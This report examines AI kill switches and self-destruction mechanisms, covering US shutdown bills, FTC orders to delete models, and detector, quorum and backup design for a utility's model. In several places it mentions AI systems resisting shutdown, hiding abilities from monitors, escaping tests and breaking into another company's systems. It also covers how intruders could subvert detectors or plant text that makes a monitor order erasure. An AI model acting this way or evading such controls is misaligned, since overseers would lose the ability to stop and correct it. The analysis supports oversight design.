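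A self-destruction mechanism would let someone who had secretly altered a model destroy the evidence. Suppose an intruder fine-tunes an electric utility's model to recommend switching off the wrong lines during a storm. Investigators could find the changes by comparing the model's weights with the original's. But if the intruder triggers the mechanism first, the altered weights become unreadable, and a backup from before the intrusion wouldn't show how they had been changed.

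The destruction might not look suspicious, because staff would see a model give dangerous advice and a fail-safe destroy it as designed. They might blame a fault in the model, restore the earlier version and leave the intruder's access in place. To discover the intrusion, they would need records of who had changed the weights and who had sent the erase command, stored where neither the intruder nor the mechanism could reach them.

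## Do laws and official proposals ask for shutdown or destruction?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives (H.R. 9917), would let officials order a company to stop a model, but the company would then have to preserve the weights. This would keep evidence of how the model went wrong, which a self-destruction mechanism can erase. Other recent proposals also aim to stop or restrict systems. American regulators have made companies destroy models, but mainly because of how the companies obtained or used people's data.

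### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. Based on the training costs RAND reported, Google's Gemini Ultra would be above that threshold and GPT-4 below it. The bill would cover a system only if the company also offers it to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

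The revenue test could leave out new models if it applies to each model separately rather than to a company's combined revenue from all its models. In that case, the law wouldn't cover a model released in March until the following January at the earliest, because the model earned nothing the year before. The bill doesn't specify which revenue counts, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

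The power utility in the earlier examples would fall outside the bill because it doesn't offer its model to anyone else. The bill might cover its supplier, but the supplier could stop the copy on the utility's servers only if it had built in a way to do so, such as renewal messages. The bill also leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu calls these models "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they like after release.

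### What the companies would have to be able to do

Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, which means stop running the model to produce answers;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdown, so companies might have to comply with the rules three months before they could read the standards.

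When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, including slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists throttling among the abilities the bill would require, but under the bill's text the Secretary only has to consider requiring it. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

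A company could undo every measure on either list. The bill doesn't mention deleting weights, erasing keys or disabling chips.

### What an emergency order would involve

An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary, acting through CISA, consults the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence, then decides whether there has been a "covered incident".
2. If there has, the Secretary can order the company to take action proportionate to the incident.
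3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did while it ran), notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. Officials check this through an audit, an inspection or the system's operating data.
5. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the answer is no. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

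The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders, so a mistaken order could stop a model for a week before the company got an answer. A company earning $500 million a year from the model would lose about $9.6 million that week but could then restart the model. If the order had required destroying the model, winning the appeal would not bring it back. Officials can reasonably act first and hear objections later only if they can still reverse the action.

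A company that violates the bill's emergency provisions, which include the duty to preserve the weights, could pay up to $20 million a day. If a developer's fail-safe erased the only key just after an order arrived, the developer would still have the encrypted file, but an unreadable file would hardly count as preserved weights. The bill excuses technical defects corrected within 30 days of discovery, but an erased key can't be corrected. For a covered developer, an automatic self-destruction mechanism would therefore carry legal as well as technical risk.

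The duty to preserve begins only with the order. A mechanism that triggers itself would normally finish before officials knew about the incident, since companies would have 15 days to report it. The bill wouldn't ban such a mechanism. It also doesn't specify how long the company must keep the weights or how securely, and Häggström worried about poorly guarded weights. Lieu's office says preserving records is a way to "learn from failures". Unlike Anthropic's commitment to keep its weights, this rationale doesn't concern the model's own interests.

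### Other proposals for stopping AI systems

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to give people a way to shut their systems down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Kennedy wanted the companies, not the government, to decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the request, but the Senate has not voted the bill down.

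The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, targets companies more than individual models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders has proposed an outright ban on developing or deploying superintelligent systems, and on systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

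Feldgoise and colleagues also count Senate bill S. 5417 and an executive order from California governor Gavin Newsom among recent proposals for AI kill switches. They describe these switches as ways to interrupt a system quickly or restrict what it does, which a company could do without losing the weights. Newsom's office said the order, dated 18 September 2026, would speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". A governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so a lasting duty on private developers would normally need a statute.

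In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a very large model. This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not deleting anything. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, the narrower law he signed in 2025, does not include the shutdown requirement.

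The European Union's AI Act is already law. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of electricity, so the article might apply to the utility's model.

| Measure | Who could stop the system | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
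|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or Homeland Security by order | Shutdown and milder measures, with the weights preserved after an order | In a House committee at last report |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | A way for people to shut the system down | Not law; Senate shortcut blocked |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Suspending or restricting development | Not law at last report |
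| California's executive order | Still to be settled | Work towards a kill switch | Signed in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | A halt in a safe state | Law, but this duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest |
| SB 1047 | The developer | Full shutdown of copies it controls | Vetoed in 2024 |

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that H.R. 9917 was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. A reintroduced bill may have better prospects in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be part of the House leadership. But Giella notes that President Trump promised before the elections to veto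 Democratic bills.

### Orders that do require destruction

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has repeatedly ordered companies to destroy algorithms. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had harvested from Facebook users through a personality quiz, along with any algorithms derived from that data.

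The case of Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, is closer to modern AI. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of facial recognition, kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, and used customers' photos to develop facial-recognition technology. A settlement that became final in 2021 required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed with those photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app for children had collected without parents' permission.

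Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up what one gained by breaking the law. If a company could delete the photos but keep the model, it would keep most of the benefit of having misused them. The Everalbum order covered models developed even partly from the photos. Such a rule can force a company to delete a model built mostly from lawful data, because nobody has a reliable way to remove the influence of a few examples from trained weights.

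Everalbum remained free to train an equally capable model on photos from people who had agreed. The FTC did not claim that the company's models were too dangerous for anyone to run. If the authorities ordered a developer to destroy a model because it could design biological weapons, a replacement with the same ability would defeat the purpose.

By the time a company agrees to delete a model, the FTC has investigated and the company has had a chance to defend itself. The company then has weeks to carry out the order, and an engineer can delete the files by hand, so it doesn't need a built-in self-destruction mechanism. In an emergency, by contrast, the investigation has barely started and the model is evidence. If a model were both out of control and built on stolen data, it would make sense to preserve it until investigators had finished, then delete it.

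The pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a partial exception, because its case involved harm done by a working system. The FTC alleged in 2023 that the company's facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years, which stopped the false accusations. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them, which stopped it from benefiting from the images.

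### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, warns that these proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export-control law to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu identifies the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and says they were shut down because of their advanced hacking abilities. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view of the episode, which is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Lieu also criticises the use of export law, calling it awkward.

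H.R. 9917 answers the question of who gives the order, but its answer on evidence is less satisfactory. A covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, and it can be any of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
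- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Three of these let officials act before anyone is hurt, which is sensible if the danger is growing. But the bill sets no standard of proof, and a model's "intention" is very hard to establish. Loss of control also includes acting against instructions in a "high-stakes context", which could cover an ordinary error in a hospital or power station. The main protection against overreaction is that the response must be proportionate.

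In other ways the definition seems too narrow. If a developer discovers that its model is extremely good at designing weapons, but the model has done nothing wrong, there is no covered incident. This is Häggström's scenario, and it is close to the Anthropic case that Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill.

The Hugging Face breach, the other incident behind the bill, might not qualify either. Broadband Breakfast points out that it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. But the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment", and agents inside another company's systems have arguably left it. Congress could remove the doubt by covering any system that escapes from a test.

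Feldgoise and colleagues say that before officials order a stop, they need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking the criminal's access may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader measures at once, from companies that have never worked together.

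The bill fits the first case better than the second, because the Secretary could give orders only to the covered company involved. If an escaped agent were running on a rented server, the cloud provider might be the only one able to stop it.

### Fears of disruption and misuse

Rand Paul objected that Kennedy's bill was too broad. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. The cost and revenue tests in Lieu and Moran's bill would exempt most such software, but a prescription tool built on a covered model would still fail if the model stopped. That risk is the strongest reason to make the backup systems in their bill mandatory.

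Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. Giella quotes him as saying that there aren't yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. The July attack showed that agents can break into other companies' computers, but it didn't show that they are impossible to stop. Monitoring and shutdown also depend on each other, because officials can't choose the right measure without knowing what the system is doing.

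The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is a quotation from the argument that Britain would remain exposed to systems built in the United States. This is a fair criticism of relying on a national switch, but a country could still need one for the systems it runs.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that a kill switch would cause a catastrophe. A switch could do damage if an attacker or a vindictive official controlled it. But Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill wouldn't give Homeland Security a button or direct access to anyone's servers. The company's own staff would carry out the order, so a hacker who broke into the department would still have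 to deceive them.

A genuine order issued for political reasons is harder to resist. The bill would require a report to Congress after every order and allow an appeal to the courts, but both would come after the model has stopped. For a small covered company, the penalty of $20 million a day for defying an order would far exceed the roughly $1.4 million a day it earns from the model. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might prefer to pay the penalty, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

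Lieu responds to the fear that the bill would hold back innovation by saying that it doesn't affect how companies build their models. He compares the bill to crash testing for cars. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that customers will trust AI with more important work if its developer can stop it. That seems plausible for a switch that only causes an outage, but a hospital or power utility would have good reason to hesitate before relying on a model if an official, or someone impersonating one, could order its permanent destruction.

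## How can one decide whether to build such a mechanism, and limit the damage if it misfires?

Shutdown and self-destruction mechanisms will both sometimes trigger by mistake, but mistaken self-destruction does more harm because it is permanent. A power utility should therefore build a self-destruction mechanism for its model only if it would prevent enough harm that a shutdown couldn't to outweigh the added harm from mistakes.

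### Weighing rare emergencies against wrong triggers

The comparison needs four estimates:

- *e*, the yearly chance of an emergency that only destruction can end;
- *H*, the harm that destruction would avert in that emergency;
- *f*, the number of false and hostile triggers per year;
- *L*, the extra loss from permanence, which is the cost of losing the model minus the cost of the outage that a shutdown would have caused.

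Destruction is better than shutdown if

*e* × *H* > *f* × *L*

The left side is easy to overestimate. An emergency that a shutdown would have ended doesn't belong in *e*, however serious. If the mechanism destroys the model in such an emergency, the loss belongs on the right side, so *f* has to include real emergencies in which destruction was unnecessary. *L* should include whatever the operator could have learned from a halted model.

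For the utility, erasing the key helps mainly when a thief already has the encrypted weights and is close to getting the key. Suppose, for illustration, that this has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and that the thief would do $100 million of damage. The expected benefit is $10,000 a year. Suppose also that the mechanism misfires once in 50 years, and that being unable to recover the key adds $4 million to the loss, because the utility has to repeat the fine-tuning, test the new model and run its control room without a model for several weeks. The expected loss is $80,000 a year, so the utility shouldn't build the mechanism.

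Changing one or two of the numbers can reverse the answer:

| Case | Expected benefit per year | Expected loss per year | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10,000 | $80,000 | No |
| The thief would do $1 billion of damage | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Wrong triggers happen once in 500 years | $10,000 | $8,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| A backup cuts the extra loss to $200,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | Yes, if the thief can't get the backup |
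| $1 billion of damage, but the model costs $50 million to replace | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | No |

The last case is a problem for developers of the most capable models. Those models could do the most harm in the wrong hands, but they are also the most expensive to replace, so *H* and *L* tend to rise together.

Nobody has measured *e* for an AI system, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If the true chance in the starting case were 1 in 100, the benefit would be $1 million a year and the utility should build the mechanism. It may be easier to argue about the ratio of wrong triggers to emergencies in which destruction is necessary. Rearranging the formula shows that the operator can accept a ratio of up to *H*/*L*. In the starting case that limit is 25, but the mechanism's ratio would be 200.

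### Why most alarms would be false

An automatic mechanism needs a detector, and even a very good detector mostly raises false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Suppose an emergency of any kind, including those a shutdown would end, happens on one day in 10,000. The detector catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary days. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

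In other words, over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the utility would expect one real alarm and ten false ones.

People tend to focus on the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the emergency is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this mistake with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small computer network that records a million events a day, of which 20 come from real intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

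Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector much more than the share of intrusions it catches does. Likewise, if the utility's detector caught every emergency instead of 99%, an alarm would still be only about 9% likely to be real. Cutting false alarms from 0.1% of days to 0.01% would raise that likelihood to about 50%.

Destroying the model at every alarm is even less justified than it appears from the 9%, because a shutdown would end most real emergencies. With the starting numbers, the detector would raise about 4,000 alarms for each one that required destruction. If each unnecessary loss cost $4 million, destroying the model every time would be worthwhile only if each necessary destruction averted more than $16 billion in harm.

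A second check before acting can help a lot. If it is as accurate as the detector and its mistakes are independent of the detector's, an alarm it confirms is 99% likely to be real. But a second check that uses the same logs may make the same mistakes. If it confirms half of the detector's false alarms, an alarm it confirms is only about 16% likely to be real.

Axelsson also expects a security officer who receives mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting before responding, and waiting is much easier to accept if the model is already off.

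### Voting among detectors

Engineers who protect chemical plants and oil platforms have long dealt with this trade-off. They often install several sensors and combine their signals. In a two-of-three system, for example, the plant stops if at least two of its three sensors signal danger.

Suppose each detector develops hidden faults at a rate *λ*, and staff test it at intervals of *τ*. A detector with a hidden fault will miss an emergency, and nobody will know about the fault until the next test. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* derives simplified formulas for the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system doesn't respond when it should.

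With one detector, the chance of a fault during the interval is about *λτ*. On average the fault begins halfway through, so the detector is out of action for about *λτ*/2 of the time. If either of two detectors can trigger the system, it fails only when both are faulty. The chance of that at time *t* is about (*λt*)², which averages (*λτ*)²/3 over the interval. If both detectors have to agree, a fault in either one disables the system, so the average chance of failure is about 2 × *λτ*/2 = *λτ*. A two-of-three system fails if any of its three pairs of detectors is faulty, so the average is about 3 × (*λτ*)²/3 = (*λτ*)².

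False triggers follow the opposite pattern. Let *s* be the rate at which one detector wrongly votes for action, and *d* how long a wrong vote lasts before someone clears it. If one vote is enough, two detectors cause twice as many false triggers as one. If both must agree, either can go wrong first, but the other must go wrong before the first is cleared, so the rate is 2*s* × *sd* = 2*s*²*d*. If two of three must agree, any of the three can go wrong first and either of the others can join it, so the rate is 3*s* × 2*sd* = 6*s*²*d*. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives formulas that reduce to these when the detectors have no faults in common.

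The table is based on one hidden fault every 50 years, one test a year, a wrong vote on 0.1% of days, and one day to clear it.

| Votes needed | Failure on demand | Average time between false triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | *λτ*/2 = 1% | 2.7 years |
| One of two | (*λτ*)²/3 = 0.013% | 1.4 years |
| Two of two | *λτ* = 2% | 1,400 years |
| Two of three | (*λτ*)² = 0.04% | 460 years |

A worked comparison in the refining trade magazine PTQ (2024) gives the same four failure probabilities but includes a warning not to use such formulas for real calculations. The fuller formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) also account for repair time and faults the equipment detects itself.

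Two-of-three voting looks best overall because it improves on a single detector in both columns, but the right choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety electronics, classes the failures behind false triggers as "safe failures" because they normally leave the plant stopped and undamaged. But false triggers still interrupt production and put stress on equipment. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) adds that restarting is also hazardous. Ye warns that staff may lose trust in a system with frequent false triggers and bypass it, leaving the plant unprotected.

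Erasing a model's only key by mistake isn't a safe failure in this sense. In the starting case, a 2% chance that the mechanism fails when needed loses only $200 of the $10,000 yearly benefit, while a single detector that erased the key at every alarm would mistakenly destroy about $1.5 million worth of models a year. The utility should therefore make shutdown easy to trigger and key erasure very hard, even if erasure then fails more often when needed.

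### Shared faults and attackers

The figure of 460 years depends on the detectors failing independently, which they rarely do. They may run the same software, draw power from the same supply or rely on the same clock. Engineers commonly assume that a fraction *β* of each detector's faults affects all of them at once. For two-of-three voting, the formulas then become

failure on demand = ((1 − *β*)*λτ*)² + *βλτ*/2

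false triggers = 6((1 − *β*)*s*)²*d* + *βs*

If *β* is 10%, the chance of failing on demand rises from 0.04% to 0.13%. False triggers go from one every 460 years to one every 26, and shared faults cause about 95% of them. In Lundteigen and Rausand's own two-of-three example, shared faults account for about 87% of the chance of failing on demand.

Voting alone is not enough. In the utility's case, one wrong erasure every 26 years would cost about $153,000 a year on average, roughly 15 times the expected benefit.

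Adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, Groot (2025) writes the part of the failure probability that comes from shared causes as *β* times the failure probability of a single detector. Extra copies don't reduce this part, but different kinds of detector might. The utility could use one that examines the model's answers, one that monitors network traffic for unusual activity, and one that compares the model's advice with a conventional calculation of power flows. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) base their values of *β* on operating experience in the petroleum industry. Detectors of AI misbehaviour don't have a comparable record, so the 10% used here is a guess.

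Sometimes all the detectors work correctly and still raise a false alarm. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* mentions flame detectors that respond to a welder's torch. The flame is real, but there is no fire to put out, and three detectors would respond to it just as one would. For an AI model, the equivalent might be a safety exercise in which staff deliberately provoke dangerous answers.

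The formulas also assume that faults happen at random times, but an attacker can choose the time. An intruder with an administrator's password for all three detectors can make them vote together at any moment. An intruder who controls only one detector in a two-of-three system can make it always vote for erasure. A false vote from either of the other two then triggers erasure, so the average time between false triggers falls to 1.4 years unless staff notice the stuck vote. An intruder who wants to protect a dangerous model can instead make the captured detector always vote against erasure. The other two then have to agree, and the chance of failing on demand rises to 2%.

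### The conflict over backups

A backup is the easiest protection against the mechanism firing by mistake, but it also means that the model isn't permanently destroyed even when it should be. If the utility can restore the model, someone else may be able to as well.

The conflict between deleting something permanently and being able to undo a mistake already exists in commercial key storage. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lets customers keep keys in dedicated security devices and warns that deleting a key there doesn't delete it from the devices' backups, so a device restored from a backup may still contain the key. To get rid of the key permanently, the customer has to find and delete every backup that might include it, and then can't use those backups to recover the key if deleting it was a mistake.

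Let *r* be the chance that whoever causes the emergency can also reach the backup, and *L*ᵦ the extra loss when a backup is available. The condition becomes

*e* × *H* × (1 − *r*) > *f* × *L*ᵦ

If the utility's backup has its own key at another site, *r* might be 10% and *L*ᵦ $200,000. The expected benefit falls slightly, from $10,000 to $9,000 a year, but the expected loss falls from $80,000 to $4,000. The backup makes the mechanism worth having because a thief who can steal one key probably can't steal both. However, the destruction is then irreversible only for the thief, since the utility can restore the model from its backup.

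The calculation changes if the model itself is the danger, for example because it can design biological weapons. Any usable copy preserves that danger, so *r* is close to 1 and the mechanism achieves almost nothing. The operator has to choose between keeping the backup and destroying every copy, but the decision isn't urgent once the model is off.

One compromise is a backup that takes longer to open than most emergencies last. For example, its key holders might have to wait two weeks before using the key, so that someone who threatens them can't get the model quickly. But the utility would have to wait too. If the delay raised the extra loss from a wrong trigger to $1.5 million, the expected loss would be $30,000 a year, again more than the mechanism is worth.

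### Shutting down first and destroying later

Separating shutdown from destruction reduces *f*, because a false alarm then only shuts the system down, and someone must make another decision before anything becomes permanent. The separation helps most when a delay follows, during which people can cancel.

AWS delays the irreversible step when customers delete encryption keys. A key scheduled for deletion stops working almost immediately, but AWS keeps it for a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. During that time, the customer can cancel the deletion and can set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use the key. Once the period ends, nobody can recover the key. If customers aren't sure they want to delete a key, AWS advises them to disable it instead.

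The delay makes the mechanism less useful in emergencies that develop quickly. Suppose a one-week delay would let staff discover 95% of wrong triggers, but half of the emergencies that only destruction can end would be over before the system was destroyed. For the utility without a backup, the expected loss falls from $80,000 to $4,000 a year and the benefit from $10,000 to $5,000, so the mechanism is just worth having. If a 30-day delay let staff catch 99% of wrong triggers but missed 90% of the emergencies, the loss would be $800 and the benefit $1,000. Most of the gain from waiting comes early, while people are checking what happened.

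The utility also has to cut power to the servers before the waiting period begins, because disabling a key doesn't stop a running model. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes a similar case, in which a server keeps using an encrypted disk until someone detaches it.

A right to cancel the erasure also gives an attacker or a corrupt insider a way to save a dangerous model. Cancelling should therefore leave the model locked, so that restarting it requires a separate decision.

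### Requiring several people to approve

Quorum authorisation reduces the risk that careless staff or a single hostile insider will wrongly trigger the mechanism. AWS recommends it for important settings on its security devices, so that no officer can change them alone. It also advises having at least two more officers than the minimum needed for approval, in case some are unavailable. The quorum rule needs the same protection, and AWS requires the current quorum to approve any change to the number of approvals needed.

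The utility's plan to let two of three named officers approve an erasure doesn't meet AWS's advice, but requiring three of five would. Suppose the officers act independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an erasure and an 80% chance of being reachable in an emergency.

| Rule | Chance of a wrong approval | Chance that too few officers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 10% | 20% |
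| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The larger group does better on both measures, but it takes longer to assemble, and training five people costs more than training three. As with the detectors, it is doubtful that the officers would err independently. If all five look at the same false reading on the same screen, they may all make the same mistake. At least one should have to check another way, such as by telephoning the substation.

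A quorum can be a rule that a device enforces, or it can involve splitting a secret among several people. Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* describes devices that require a set number of people, each holding part of a secret, to act together. A simple way to split a secret uses a straight line. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and three officers could receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two officers can draw the line through their points and find the secret where it crosses the vertical axis. A single point isn't enough, because a line through it could cross that axis at any number. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

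If the utility splits the password that authorises erasure, several people must cooperate to destroy the model. If it splits the decryption key, several people must cooperate to use the model, but it can be destroyed if enough of them refuse to provide their shares or lose them. A key that any *k* of *n* people can rebuild is lost once *n* − *k* + 1 shares are gone. That means losing two shares in a two-of-three scheme, or four in a two-of-five scheme. Splitting the key also fails if anyone keeps a copy after the officers have rebuilt it.

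### Isolating the trigger

Keeping the erase command off the network makes it harder for an attacker to trigger, because a stolen password isn't enough and an officer has to turn a physical switch on the security device. This also delays erasure until an officer reaches the device, and it doesn't help if armed attackers already occupy the building. To cover that case, the device needs an automatic tamper response, which can also go off by mistake.

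The trigger should also be out of the model's reach. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment such as power grids. It recommends sending data from the equipment's network out to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

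Under this advice, the utility could let an AI monitor raise an alarm, and perhaps shut the model down if staff can cope without it. Only people should be able to order an erasure, because an attacker might use planted text to make the monitor order one.

### Limiting the scope and rehearsing on copies

Giving each site its own key limits what one command can destroy, and so reduces *L*. If the sites also use devices from different manufacturers, a single firmware fault is less likely to erase every key. However, staff must maintain more equipment and keep track of more keys, and a thief has an additional copy to look for. To destroy every copy in an emergency, staff would also have to visit each site in turn.

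Rehearsals reduce the chance of failure on demand. If a single trigger develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average, it will be out of action about 1% of the time if staff test it annually, and about 9% of the time over a decade if nobody tests it. Staff can't fully test the real mechanism without losing the model, but they can load a worthless model, encrypt it with a temporary key, erase the key and confirm that the file won't open. They should do this on separate equipment first, because a rehearsal that accidentally erases the live key is a false trigger. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly recommend testing AI systems thoroughly outside live operations before putting them into live use.

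Rehearsing the recovery is even more important. Suppose nobody has tried the backup for years and there is a 50% chance it won't restore. The average extra loss from a wrong trigger is then about $2.1 million instead of $200,000, and the expected loss of $42,000 a year outweighs the benefit. Regular rehearsals that cut the chance of a failed restoration to 2% would reduce the expected loss to about $5,500 a year.

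### A complete design for the utility

The utility's design would work like this:

1. **Working without the model.** Control-room staff regularly run the grid by conventional methods. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend being able to fall back on manual control or traditional automation, and warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to manage without it.
2. **Shutdown.** Three different kinds of detector watch the model. If two of them agree, or if any officer presses a button, a switch outside the servers cuts their power. The model has no connection to the switch.
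3. **Lock.** The security device refuses to unlock the weights until three of five officers, based at different sites, approve a restart. Staff save the logs outside the system and investigate.
4. **Delayed erasure.** Three of the five officers can start a seven-day countdown at the device to erase that site's key. Three can also cancel it, but the model stays locked.
5. **Immediate erasure.** If someone breaks open the device, it erases that site's key at once.
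6. **Backup.** An offline drive at another site holds the weights under a separate key, which is split among five people who aren't the approving officers. Any three can rebuild it. No single command reaches both keys, and destroying the backup is always a separate decision that people carry out by hand.
7. **Rehearsal.** Twice a year, staff erase the key to a worthless model and restore the real one from the backup onto isolated servers. They also check that a factory reset can't bypass the officers.

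An armed group that seized the main site would find a locked model, and the officers there couldn't unlock it by themselves. Breaking open the device would erase the key. A burglar who copied the encrypted weights and then stole the device would face the same obstacle. If the officers approved an erasure by mistake, they would have a week to notice. After that, restoring the backup would take about a day's work. The design doesn't protect against a thief who reaches both sites, or one who copies the readable weights from a running server before anyone notices.

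Suppose the device's tamper response misfires once in 100 years and the officers wrongly complete an erasure once in 1,000. If restoring from the backup works 98% of the time, the expected loss is about $3,000 a year. The expected benefit is at most $9,000, because the thief has a 10% chance of also getting the backup. The $6,000 difference might not pay for the rehearsals.

The shutdown, the lock and the backup are worth having anyway, since they also help with faults, fires and outages. For a model like this one, the utility should use the tamper response that comes with a commercial security device but shouldn't pay to develop its own destructive mechanism. If the stolen model could do $10 billion of damage, the expected benefit would be about $900,000 a year, and building one could be worth the money.
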